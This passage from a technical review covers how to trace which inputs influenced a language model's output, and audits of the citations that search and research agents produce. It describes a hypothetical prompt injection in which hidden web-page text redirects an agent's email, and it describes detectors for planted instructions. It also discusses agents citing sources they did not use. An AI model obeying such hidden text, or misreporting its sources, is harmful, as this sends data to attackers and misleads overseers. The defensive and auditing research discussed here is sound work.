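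These results are consistent with the null result from the planting test. The third column measures whether sources support claims, not whether the model relied on those sources, and Chen and colleagues say explicitly that their method enforces only support. Their starting model had learned from carefully filtered examples, so it began with good citation habits that further training could weaken. The last column concerns reliance more directly, but for whole answers rather than individual citations.

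Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*, found a similar weakness in general question answering. By their measure, a 7-billion-parameter agent rewarded only for correct answers used supporting evidence 21.9% of the time, compared with 60.7% when the reward also depended on how much the evidence influenced the agent's next step. This shows that answer-only rewards leave evidence unused, but not that they made the problem worse, because the researchers reported no figure for the model before training.

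*Beyond Correctness* (2025) studies a related problem, whether a search agent's stated reasoning agrees with its searches and its answer. An agent could be consistent in this way and still cite the wrong passage.

### Larger models and deployed agents

Larger models know more, so they have more opportunity to answer from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested recent models on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web-search questions. Without any tools, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. When the models could search, more than half of their queries started from their own guesses rather than from something they had retrieved. After retrieving evidence that supported the right answer, they used it less than a third of the time. Evidence counted as used only if it appeared in the model's reasoning or answer within three rounds, so the measure would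 miss any influence that the model didn't write down.

The researchers also had six models search a collection with all the supporting documents removed. The average score fell to 6.2%, compared with 26.1% when the models didn't search. The researchers conclude that the models use search mainly to confirm guesses. But the result also suggests that retrieved text can lead a model away from an answer it could otherwise have given, which would be a form of reliance on sources.

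Other experiments show that agents can depend heavily on what they find. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compared agents on 366 questions for which some agents had found the key evidence and others hadn't. Those that found it were right 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%. Some agents may have found the evidence because they already suspected the answer. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) changed the evidence themselves. One misleading document raised the share of reports that endorsed a false conclusion from 0% to 54.7%, on average, across several research agents, including Gemini Deep Research.

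Whether a model could have post-rationalised therefore depends partly on the question. Every model in *LiveBrowseComp* scored below 2% without tools on new questions about obscure events of the previous 90 days. If the agency had announced the subsidy's closing date only in September 2026, the agent could hardly have learned it in training, but it could still have taken the date from the newspaper and cited the agency.

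Memory can also determine which sources a model sees. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) replayed commercial questions through the APIs of three search engines, using small model versions. ChatGPT cited only pages its own search had retrieved, but it included brand names from memory in its queries, and 46% of its brand mentions had no supporting page. If a model searches for a brand from memory and then cites the page it finds, both memory and the page have contributed to the answer, and labeling the citation simply faithful or unfaithful would hide this combined influence.

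None of these studies tested whether planted words changed a large agent's citations during its own searches, so rates such as 14% still describe small models given fixed passages. Commercial products are harder to test because an experimenter doesn't control the pages and may not know which ones the agent read. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) notes that GPT-4o's logs seemed to disclose only the pages the model cited. Such logs would omit the uncited passages that the main planting test needs.

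### Does reliance matter if the source supports the claim?

Researchers disagree on what "faithful" means. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) calls a citation faithful if the source supports the claim, which is citation correctness in this report's terms. A high "faithfulness" score in such a study doesn't measure whether the model relied on the source.

There is a reasonable case for caring only about whether a cited source supports the claim. People often write a fact from memory and look up a reference afterwards, and readers don't mind as long as the reference is good.

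Wallat and colleagues argue that a citation is a kind of explanation, and that readers' trust is justified only if the citation reflects how the model reached its answer. Van Dort and Heuss worry especially about people who can't assess the sources themselves and are reassured by the citation. But those readers would be at just as much risk if a model did rely on the cited source but had misread it. They most need someone competent to check whether the source supports the claim.

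Support checks would also catch the errors in some of the examples that researchers use to argue for faithfulness. Chen and colleagues imagine an agent that recommends the right heart drug but claims from memory that it reduces cardiovascular events by 38%, when the trial it cites found 14%. A doctor who compares the claim with the trial will find the error without knowing where the 38% came from.

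One-sided evidence is harder to catch. An agent that settles on an answer and then searches for confirmation could cite a supporting source for every sentence while ignoring one that disagrees, and each citation would pass a check for support. An overseer could still find the problem by reading the uncited sources in the log, so even here a test of reliance isn't the only way to detect it.

Reliance matters more to a firm that has to predict its agent's future behavior. Suppose the subsidy closes on the same date every year and the model learned that date in training. The first memo is correct, and the agency's page supports it. If the agency later changes the date, the model may repeat the old one and cite the updated page. Checking the first memo's citation would not reveal this risk, but showing the model a copy of the page with a different date might.

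Support is often the wrong test for actions. Suppose the agent emails the memo to an address that nobody at the consultancy recognises. When asked why, it cites the user's instruction to write a memo to the client. That instruction fits the action much as a supporting page fits a claim, but the address may have come from hidden text on a web page. If the consultancy accepts the explanation and rewrites the instruction, the hidden text could redirect the next memo too. To find out which text caused the fault, the consultancy has to rerun the step with either the instruction or the hidden text removed.

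## Methods for computing which inputs influenced an output

Context attribution also relies on removing a text and rerunning the step, and it scores each passage in the context for its influence on a given output. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) named the problem in *ContextCite* and distinguished it from finding sources that support a statement. If a model misreads a page and bases a statement on it, the page should therefore get a high score even though it doesn't support the statement.

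### Removing one passage at a time

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Multiplying the probabilities of a sentence's tokens gives the probability of the whole sentence. Software can calculate this for a sentence that already exists, so the model doesn't have to write it again. Leave-one-out compares the result for the full context with the result for a context that lacks one passage:

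scoreᵢ = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without passage i)

R is the output, Q is the user's instruction and C is the set of passages. To examine one sentence of a longer answer, the software treats that sentence as R and keeps everything the model wrote before it. A score of 0 means the passage made no difference, 0.69 means it doubled the sentence's probability, and a negative score means it made the sentence less likely.

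Suppose the context for the memo contains the agency's page, the newspaper article and a guide to the application form. The model gives "the subsidy closes on 30 June 2027" a probability of 0.80. The table shows invented figures for two cases. In case 1, only the agency's page gives the date, and in case 2, the newspaper article gives it too.

| Passage removed | Case 1: probability | Case 1: score | Case 2: probability | Case 2: score |
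|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency's page | 0.02 | 3.69 | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| Newspaper article | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Guide to the form | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Agency's page and article together | 0.02 | 3.69 | 0.02 | 3.69 |

Leave-one-out works in case 1. In case 2, both sources score near zero because the model can produce much the same output from either one alone, and an overseer could wrongly conclude that the model used neither. Removing both at once exposes the mistake, but the overseer has to know which two passages to remove, and 20 passages give 190 possible pairs.

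Removing text can also change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Removing the second sentence makes "he" refer to John. On the agency's page, removing a sentence that names one class of applicant could make the next date seem to apply to everyone.

### Sharing the credit between duplicates

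Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who produced it. To compute a passage's Shapley value, software adds the passages one by one in every possible order and averages the change that passage makes.

In case 2 the guide has no effect, so only the order of the other two matters. If the agency's page comes first, it raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.78, a gain of 3.66 in log probability. If it comes second, it raises the probability from 0.76 to 0.80, a gain of 0.05. The page's value is the average of these gains, 1.86. The same calculation gives the newspaper article 1.83, and the two values add up to the full effect of 3.69.

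These values reflect that either source alone would have been enough for the model to give the date, not that the model took half the date from each. They are still sufficient to find the memo if the newspaper later prints a correction.

This method requires a lot of computation because three passages can form 8 different contexts, and 20 can form more than a million. Software therefore uses only a sample of them, but even that is slow for long contexts.

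### Estimating the scores from fewer runs

ContextCite removes passages at random and looks for a pattern in the results. It usually works on single sentences, in three steps:

1. Remove each sentence of the context with a probability of one half, and calculate the probability of the original output. Repeat this 32 times or more.
2. Convert each probability p to log(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear model better.
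3. Fit a linear model that predicts these values from which sentences were present. Each sentence's weight is its score.

The fitting method, called LASSO, pushes most weights to zero, which suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. As a result, 32 runs are enough for a context of 98 sentences in one of the paper's examples. Attribution then takes about 32 times as much compute as writing the answer, but the runs can be done in parallel and reused for every statement in the answer.

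Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear model to fail when many sources contain the same information. How badly it fails depends on the number of copies. Two copies of the date disappear together in about a quarter of the random removals, so the fit can still detect their effect. Five copies disappear together only once in 32 removals on average, so a short series of runs may not include a case where all five are gone. A user can hold back a few runs and check whether the fitted model predicts them.

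Exact leave-one-out needs one pass through the model for each passage, plus one for the full context. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) presents three ways to reduce this computation. The first is to reuse the model's stored calculations for the text before the removed passage, which made the process about 1.6 times faster in practice. The second is to score whole paragraphs first, then examine sentences only in the highest-scoring ones. The third is to use a smaller model from the same family for the scoring. The scores of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those of a 70-billion-parameter one.

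Combining these methods made attribution more than 300 times faster. However, AttriBoT aims to reproduce leave-one-out scores, so it should also miss duplicates.

### Reading the model's attention

When a language model processes a token, hundreds of components called attention heads each calculate attention weights, which determine how much the head draws on each earlier token. The model computes these weights anyway, so using them for attribution takes little extra computation. Averaging them over all the heads performed nearly as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini.

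Some heads' attention indicates an input's influence more accurately than others'. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) therefore gave each head a coefficient and adjusted the coefficients until the weighted attention predicted the effects of randomly removing parts of the input. This took 32 removals on each of 2,000 examples, or about 64,000 passes through the model. Scoring a new answer then took less than half the time of a single pass, and the scores were about as accurate as those from fitting a new linear model to many removals for each answer.

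Duplicates cause trouble here too, because the model spreads its attention over them. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) proves under simplified conditions that the highest attention weight any token can receive falls as more tokens with similar internal representations contribute to the same output. The method therefore draws random subsets of the passages, so that fewer duplicates appear together, and averages each passage's scores over the subsets. It counts only the tokens in each passage that receive the most attention.

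In a test on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, the researchers hid malicious texts among the passages and used each method to pick five texts as likely causes of the output. Of the texts picked by AttnTrace, 95% were malicious, compared with 80% for TracLLM, an earlier method that searches long contexts by removing passages. AttnTrace took about 10 seconds per answer, while TracLLM took more than 100. But the malicious texts were designed to control the output, so they may be easier to find than an ordinary passage that supplied a fact such as a date.

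### A method with a guarantee

None of these shortcuts has a proof of accuracy for modern models. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) provided one in November for leave-one-out scores. Its method scales down parts of the context instead of deleting them. The number wᵢ sets how much of part i is removed, from 0 (fully present) to 1 (removed), and φ(w) is the log-probability of the output at those settings.

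The method writes φ as a Taylor series. The first-order terms describe the effect of dimming each part slightly, and the terms of order r include the joint effects of dimming r parts. The guarantee requires φ to be stable, which means that the size of the order-r terms, ‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖, satisfies

‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ ≤ α(B)/Bʳ

for every positive B and every order r, where α(B) does not grow with the length of the context. Put simply, complicated interactions between many parts must fade very quickly.

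The algorithm calculates the first-order effects exactly. It estimates the rest by measuring how those effects change when it dims all the parts at once in random proportions, and by directly evaluating the parts whose estimates look least certain. If φ is stable, then with 99% probability every error is at most proportional to a chosen tolerance ε. The number of evaluations grows in proportion to √(log(1/ε))/ε and doesn't depend on the length of the context. Liaw and colleagues proved that no algorithm restricted to the same kinds of query can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

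With the constants in the proof, however, an ε of 1/16 and a 99% chance of success require at least 13,000 evaluations, each slower than an ordinary pass. Such constants are often pessimistic, but the guarantee is mainly useful for scoring every token of a very long context. An overseer with a dozen web pages can instead remove them one at a time.

In the experiment, Llama-3.2-1B read only 12 short news items, one of which said that a ceramic coating turns blue when heated, and answered a question about the coating. The researchers evaluated the coating item exactly and used the sketch for the other 11. The estimated sizes of the terms fell over the first four orders, which is consistent with stability but doesn't establish it for larger models or for an agent's context. Even perfect leave-one-out scores would miss the duplicates in case 2.

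### How current methods compare

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, July 2026) compares four methods, including TokenShapley, which scores individual tokens. The table gives the results for the largest model tested, Qwen3-32B. The first two measures use HotpotQA, and the last two use cybersecurity questions.

| Method | Fall in log-probability without the top-scored source | Match between predicted and actual effects of removal | Top three passages necessary and sufficient | Same ranking after the model learns the material |
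|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 26.5 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| AttriBoT | 27.0 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| TracLLM | 25.8 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| TokenShapley | 1.2 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

The third measure is based on correct answers instead of probabilities. TracLLM's top three passages alone recovered all of the accuracy that the context added, but removing them lost only 44% of it, presumably because the remaining passages could often supply the same information. The score is the geometric mean, √(1.00 × 0.44) = 0.66.

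The best method depends on the measure. Trinh and colleagues point out that the first measure resembles the calculation behind leave-one-out and the second resembles the one behind ContextCite, so each favours methods that use a similar calculation. The ranking also changes with the model. On Llama 3 8B, removing ContextCite's top source lowered the log-probability by 41.7, compared with 23.3 for AttriBoT's. No method can score higher than exact leave-one-out on this measure, so AttriBoT's approximations or some detail of the set-up probably explain the gap.

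### What the model already knows

If a model learned the closing date in training, removing the agency's page may not change the output. Trinh and colleagues studied this problem by teaching models new material and checking how the scores changed.

The researchers took 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity from the WMDP benchmark. To each they added six passages, three from a collection they then trained the models on and three from one they held back. They ran every attribution method on each model before and after this training. In their view, a fair comparison of the passages would rank them the same both times, because a passage that supports the answer still supports it after the model has learned the fact.

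The rankings changed considerably. Agreement ranged from 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale that gives the top places the most weight and where 1 means identical rankings. The researchers also adapted each method to classify passages as coming from the training collection or the held-back one. The best score was 0.52, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

There are two reasons for caution about these results. First, if a score is meant to measure what caused the output, a passage's score should fall once the model can produce the output without it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe this behaviour as unintuitive but consistent with the purpose of ContextCite. The lower score misleads only someone who reads it as a measure of relevance, such as a firm that discards low-scoring documents and loses the evidence it needs to verify an answer.

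Second, the test of origins used only questions that the trained model could answer correctly without any passages. Removing a passage that answers such a question should therefore change little, whether the passage is familiar or held-back. This design may partly explain the near-random result, but the result still shows that nobody should use these scores to tell remembered facts from newly read ones.

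If every passage has a low score, the model may have relied on memory, several passages may contain the same fact, or the statement may follow from something earlier in the answer. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' example, a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The context supplies the birth year, but it may get no score for the second sentence because the first sentence still gives the year when the software removes the source.

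The overseer can narrow this down with a few more runs, first removing all the passages together. If the probability of "30 June 2027" falls sharply, the passages mattered and probably duplicate one another. If it stays high, the overseer also removes any earlier mention of the date in the memo and in the instruction. If the probability is still high, the date probably comes from training. Finally, the overseer can change the date in every passage. Unlike the planting test, which copies words into another passage, this shows whether the model's output follows its sources when they contradict its training.

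### Training models to cite what they use

The same removals can improve the citations that a model writes. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, reward a citation if the statement becomes unlikely without the cited sentences and stays likely with only those sentences:

reward = log p(statement | cited text only) − log p(statement | context without the cited text)

In case 2, citing only the agency's page earns a reward of log 0.78 − log 0.76, or about 0.03. Citing both the page and the newspaper article earns 3.69, so the reward should encourage a model to cite all the interchangeable sources.

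The researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter model that already wrote citations. For each statement, they had it propose ten sets of citations and kept the one with the highest reward. This raised the citation score on a benchmark of long documents from 73.8 to 77.5 out of 100. Training the model to prefer the better citations raised the score to 77.9 without the extra proposals, and combining both methods raised it to 79.1. The answers remained about as accurate as before.

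The reward depends on what the model uses, but in the benchmark, GPT-4o judged citations by whether the cited sentences supported the statements. The reported improvement is therefore in citation correctness, and the benchmark didn't separately measure citation faithfulness. ContextCite's top sources scored only 68.9 as citations, even with 256 removals.

Training also made the model cite too much. The best of ten citations tended to be slightly longer, so the model learned to write long ones. On HotpotQA, its citations grew from 84 tokens to 153, and its score fell from 64.1 to 60.5. Chuang and colleagues fixed this by adding random nearby sentences to the shorter citations in the training pairs, so that length no longer distinguished good citations from bad. The score then rose to 71.5. Balancing the lengths doesn't help when the model can already state the fact without the source, because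 removing the right source then barely changes the reward.

### Tracing a tool call to the text that prompted it

The model also generates tool calls as text, so the same calculation applies to them. Suppose the agent emails the memo to an unfamiliar address, and the model gave that address a probability of 0.95. Removing the user's instruction lowers the probability to 0.90, so the instruction scores 0.05. Removing the hidden text on a web page lowers it to 0.001, so the hidden text scores 6.86. The hidden text supplied the address, though the instruction may explain why the agent sent an email at all. An overseer should therefore score the choice of tool and each argument separately.

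There is some evidence that attribution can identify planted instructions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted instructions that led models to give the attacker's answer, and ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) extends attribution to agents' decisions and separates those driven by memory from those driven by tool results, but its test set has only eight specially constructed runs.

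Long runs are harder to analyze because influence passes through intermediate texts. If the harness replaced a web page with the model's summary, attribution at the final step will point to the summary. The overseer then has to repeat the analysis at the step that produced the summary, which requires the saved context for that step too. The overseer can instead remove the page at the start and rerun everything, but the agent may then take a different path for unrelated reasons, so a single rerun is weak evidence of the page's influence.

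Another approach is to have a language model read the log. *TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) gives a model the user's complaint and the agent's steps in reverse order, and asks for the earliest step that introduced the error. On 60 synthetic runs of up to 16 steps, the model named the right step 72.7% of the time. The method doesn't require rerunning the agent, but it relies on remarks in the agent's reasoning such as "According to the KB [knowledge base]". If the agent misreports its source, the diagnosis is likely to repeat the mistake.

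Sometimes an overseer only needs to know whether an agent had good grounds for an action. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) gives the example of an agent refunding one of several charges. Before issuing the refund, the agent should have established that this particular charge is a duplicate, is eligible and has the requested amount. Evidence about another charge doesn't count, even if the amounts match. An overseer can determine this from a log, without estimating how much each input influenced the agent.

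### Labels that travel with the data

Security researchers instead label data by its origin and carry the labels forward, so that the harness can check them before a tool call runs. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) sets out the basic rule that a model's output inherits the labels of everything in its context.

In the memo run, the user's instruction is trusted and the agency's page is not, because anyone might have tampered with the page. Once the page enters the context, the memo, the email request and every argument in the request carry the label "untrusted". If the policy requires a trusted recipient, the harness will block both an email to an attacker and the email to the client. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this spread of labels "label explosion", because every item eventually carries every label.

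*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes one remedy, which keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. The harness stores the text in variables, and the planner receives only their names. A second model without tools can read the page and write the memo. Because the planner takes the client's address from the user's instruction, text hidden on the page can't change the recipient. The restriction is awkward for a research agent, which often has to read one page to decide which to open next.

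Another remedy is to estimate which texts influenced the output. NeuroTaint, described in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), labels each piece of data with its source and a confidence score between 0 and 1. It passes the label on to new text only when the data contributed causally to that text. According to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), Agent-Sentry similarly tracks whether untrusted sources influenced sensitive arguments of a tool call.

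An inherited label records data flow, and is equivalent to a "used" statement in PROV. If the harness labels every input and never drops a label, the inherited labels list every text in the context that could have influenced the call, along with many that didn't. Estimated labels are closer to derivations in PROV and give a shorter list, but they can leave out text that influenced the call. Neither kind of label covers what the model learned in training.

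*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* mentions a method in which software estimates which messages influenced a response, then has the model write the response again with only those messages in its context. The new response can safely carry fewer labels because the other messages were not in the context, although they may have affected which messages the software selected.

### What an overseer of a closed model can do

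Most of these methods need more access than a provider gives its customers.

| Method | Access it needs | Available for a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, ContextCite, Shapley values | The probability of an existing output under altered contexts | Only if the provider's interface scores supplied text |
| AttriBoT | The same, plus a smaller model of the same family for the largest savings | Rarely |
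| Attention methods, including AttnTrace | Attention weights | No |
| Sketching | Derivatives, and the ability to dim parts of the input | No |
| SelfCite | Probabilities to choose citations, and the model's weights to train it | Usually only by the provider |
| Inherited origin labels | Control of the harness | Yes |

A customer who can't obtain probabilities can estimate them by running the model repeatedly. For the memo, the customer could do 20 runs with the full context and 20 with each of the three passages removed in turn, for a total of 80. Counting how often "30 June 2027" appears would easily distinguish a probability of 0.80 from 0.02, but not from 0.76. The customer also needs the saved context and continued access to the same model version. If the provider withholds the model's reasoning, the customer is missing part of what led to the answer and can't hold it fixed between runs.

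Wang and colleagues suggest substituting an open model when the original is closed. The overseer gives the open model the same context and the closed model's output, then computes the scores on the open model. This is reasonable for finding an instruction that would sway almost any model, but much weaker for tracing the closing date, because the open model had different training and can't show whether the closed model had already learned the date in training.

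## Audits of citations from deployed search and research agents

An overseer who can't compute attribution scores for a closed model can still open the pages it cites. Researchers have done this for hundreds of thousands of links. A simple request to a web address shows whether the link is dead, but checking whether a live page supports a claim requires reading the page. Large audits usually use another language model for this.

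### Links to pages that may never have existed

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch tested more than 220,000 links in two steps (*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, April 2026). Software requested each page and counted the link as dead if the server returned an error or didn't answer. It then looked for every dead link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. The researchers classified a dead link as stale if the archive had a copy, because the page had once existed, and as hallucinated if it didn't, meaning that the model probably invented the link.

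The rates of invented links come from ten models' saved answers to DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research questions. The abstract mentions 53,090 links for this part of the study, but the ten models' totals add up to 23,269. All ten models date from 2024 or 2025.

| System | Links | Dead | Apparently invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
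| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o mini search preview | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

Deep research agents search many times and write long reports. The two in the table together invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the other eight systems. However, Gemini's agent supplied almost three quarters of the two agents' links, and OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than most of the ordinary search models. The pooled rate therefore reflects Gemini's agent more than deep research agents in general.

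The other 168,021 links come from ExpertQA, a set of questions written by experts in 32 fields. For these links, Rao and colleagues report only dead-link rates: 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By field, the rates ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the researchers took the links from the search tools' records, which can include pages the answer never cited. These rates may therefore reflect stale search indexes as much as the models' citations.

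Models invent references far more often when they can't search. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (September 2026) tested models without web access. For the five models released in 2026, 35.3% of responses were fabricated references.

### Why a real page can look invented

The Wayback Machine doesn't copy every page. Suppose the agency moves its subsidy page to a new address in December, and the archive never copied the page at its old address. The link in the memo would count as hallucinated, even though the agent fetched the page on 3 November.

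The true rates could be higher or lower than those Rao and colleagues report, although they describe theirs as lower bounds. They concede that archive gaps inflate the rates. Other errors lower them. The researchers didn't count links to sites that refused automated visitors, so they would have missed any invented address on such a site.

Temporary faults also make real references look invented. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) checked whether agents' biomedical references existed. During the first check, some databases refused requests because the software had sent too many. The software treated these refusals as missing records, which inflated the count of invented references more than tenfold.

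In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (September 2026), Amani, Lee and colleagues used a stricter definition, counting a link as invented only if the server reported that the page didn't exist and the archive had no copy. They examined conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and separately tested GPT-5.3-chat, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok-4.3, all released between February and May 2026. Only 1 to 2% of cited links appeared to be invented. Newer models may well invent fewer links, but the stricter definition could also explain some of the difference from the April study.

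Some of those apparently invented links had come from the search results. Search engines normally list pages they have visited, so archive gaps probably explain at least part of the remaining 1 to 2%.

A log can show whether a system retrieved a cited page, even without an archive. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) used each research system's logs to list the pages it had retrieved, and discarded citations to any other address. An overseer could check the memo the same way, using the harness's record of the fetch. If the log is complete and the address isn't in it, the model may have invented the address or recalled a real one from training.

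### Letting models check their own links

Rao and colleagues also wrote urlhealth, a small tool that classifies links as working, dead but archived, probably hallucinated, or unknown. They gave it to three models for 435 of the ExpertQA questions so that the models could check their links and replace the bad ones before finishing an answer.

| Model | Dead links without the tool | Dead links with the tool |
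|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

A more detailed breakdown in the same paper implies 2.4% for GPT-5.1, but even that would be a large improvement. The tool could not classify 10 to 20% of the links, mostly because sites blocked it. In an earlier sample of 600 such links, 11% were dead when opened in a real browser. The method also needs a capable model. GPT-5 nano kept proposing links the tool had already rejected, sometimes for up to 14 rounds, and 7.5% of its final links were still dead.

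A working link may not lead to the source the agent used. If the agency's page had disappeared before the agent finished the memo, the model might have replaced the link with one to a news site that it had never read. The new link would pass the check, and the overseer would lose the best clue to where the date came from. Rao and colleagues didn't test whether the replacement pages supported the claims. A harness that offers a link-checking tool should log each rejected link along with its replacement.

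A dead link also isn't evidence that the agent did anything wrong. About 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's agent pointed to pages that had once existed.

### Real sources on the wrong subject

A link checker can't detect when a real source is unrelated to the claim it is cited for. *BizSage* (September 2026) examined the citations in 20 literature surveys from each of several research systems. InternAgent-1.5 produced only five invented citations, but about 40% of its real ones came from unrelated fields. The team that ran the test had built a competing system, so an independent repeat would be useful.

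Jeong's June study checks, on a larger scale, both whether cited sources exist and whether they support the claims. Three open-weight models, GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4, used ten biomedical databases to answer open research questions. Of their 4,863 citations, about 35 (0.7%) pointed to no record. A language model then read the title and abstract of each real source to judge whether it supported the claim. The share of real citations that didn't was 15.9% with GLM-5.1 as the judge and 10.6% with Claude Opus 4.7.

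In one case, a model wrote that a COVID-19 vaccine was about 91% effective and cited a PubMed number that belongs to an eye-disease study. The answer named the right trial and gave a roughly correct percentage, so only the PubMed number was wrong.

The type of identifier probably explains some of the difference between 0.7% and 15.9%. PubMed numbers its records more or less in sequence, so an invented number usually belongs to some real paper. Invented web addresses usually lead nowhere. GLM-5.1's invented references were mostly clinical trial numbers, and most possible trial numbers are unassigned. A low rate of non-existent PubMed references is therefore weak evidence that a model copied its references from a database.

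The share of citations that lacked support also varied widely between models. DeepSeek-V4 supplied 3,342 of the 4,649 real citations that GLM-5.1 judged, and its rate was 13.1%. The rate was 20.2% for Qwen3.6 and 56.7% for GLM-5.1, but GLM-5.1 supplied only 97 citations. When Jeong gave the judge the full text of 149 sources, 16.1% of the citations lacked support, so the restriction to abstracts seems not to have inflated the rate much. Non-experts who checked a sample flagged fewer citations than the models did.

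### Relevant pages that don't support the claim

In May 2026, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at PwC had 14 models write research reports with web search for *Cited but Not Verified*. They tested whether each cited link works, whether the page is about the right topic, and whether it supports the specific claim. The table gives the results for the 11 commercial models.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
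|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
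| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The other three models, OSS-120B, Llama 4 Maverick and Pixtral Large, produced a cited report in only 17% to 40% of attempts. Their support rates ranged from 24% to 51%.

For the last column, a language model judge failed a claim if the cited page contradicted or didn't mention it, or if the judge was uncertain. A correct claim with a poorly chosen link would therefore fail, so the column doesn't measure how many claims were true.

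The judge may also have marked claims as unsupported when the cited page did support them. It received only the first 5,000 characters of a page, or roughly 800 words, for the relevance test, and the paper doesn't specify a limit for the support test. If the same limit applied, the judge could have read the agency's closing date, which starts at character 1,204, but not a date on the twelfth page of a PDF.

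The software also had to match each citation to the sentences it covered. It applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, even if the citation was meant for only some of them. It then tested each sentence against each cited page separately. Suppose the memo stated that the subsidy closes on 30 June 2027 and has a budget of €40 million, with one link for the date and another for the budget. Each page would support only half of the sentence, so the judge could fail both citations.

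Onweller and colleagues calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions, but they don't report how often they agreed with it. The sample of reports also seems smaller than the stated 130 questions. All 14 shares of successful reports are possible with 30 questions per model, but five of them, including 83.3% and 96.7%, are impossible with 130. The gap between relevance and support is probably real because it is so large, but small differences between models mean little.

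### Does more searching make citations worse?

Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls for two models. The table gives the share of citations that the judge rated supportive.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
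| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. The abstract gives the average drop as "approximately 42%", but it is 42 percentage points. At least 92% of links worked and led to relevant pages at every setting.

The paper gives no sample sizes for this test. At 50 calls, Claude Opus 4.6's scores of 98.0% for working links and 61.2% for support would fit 48 and 30 out of 49 citations. With samples that small, chance could easily explain a ten-point difference between neighbouring rows. GPT-5.4's results also don't match the main test very well. In that test, commercial models made 73 to 211 tool calls, and GPT-5.4 still reached 47.7%.

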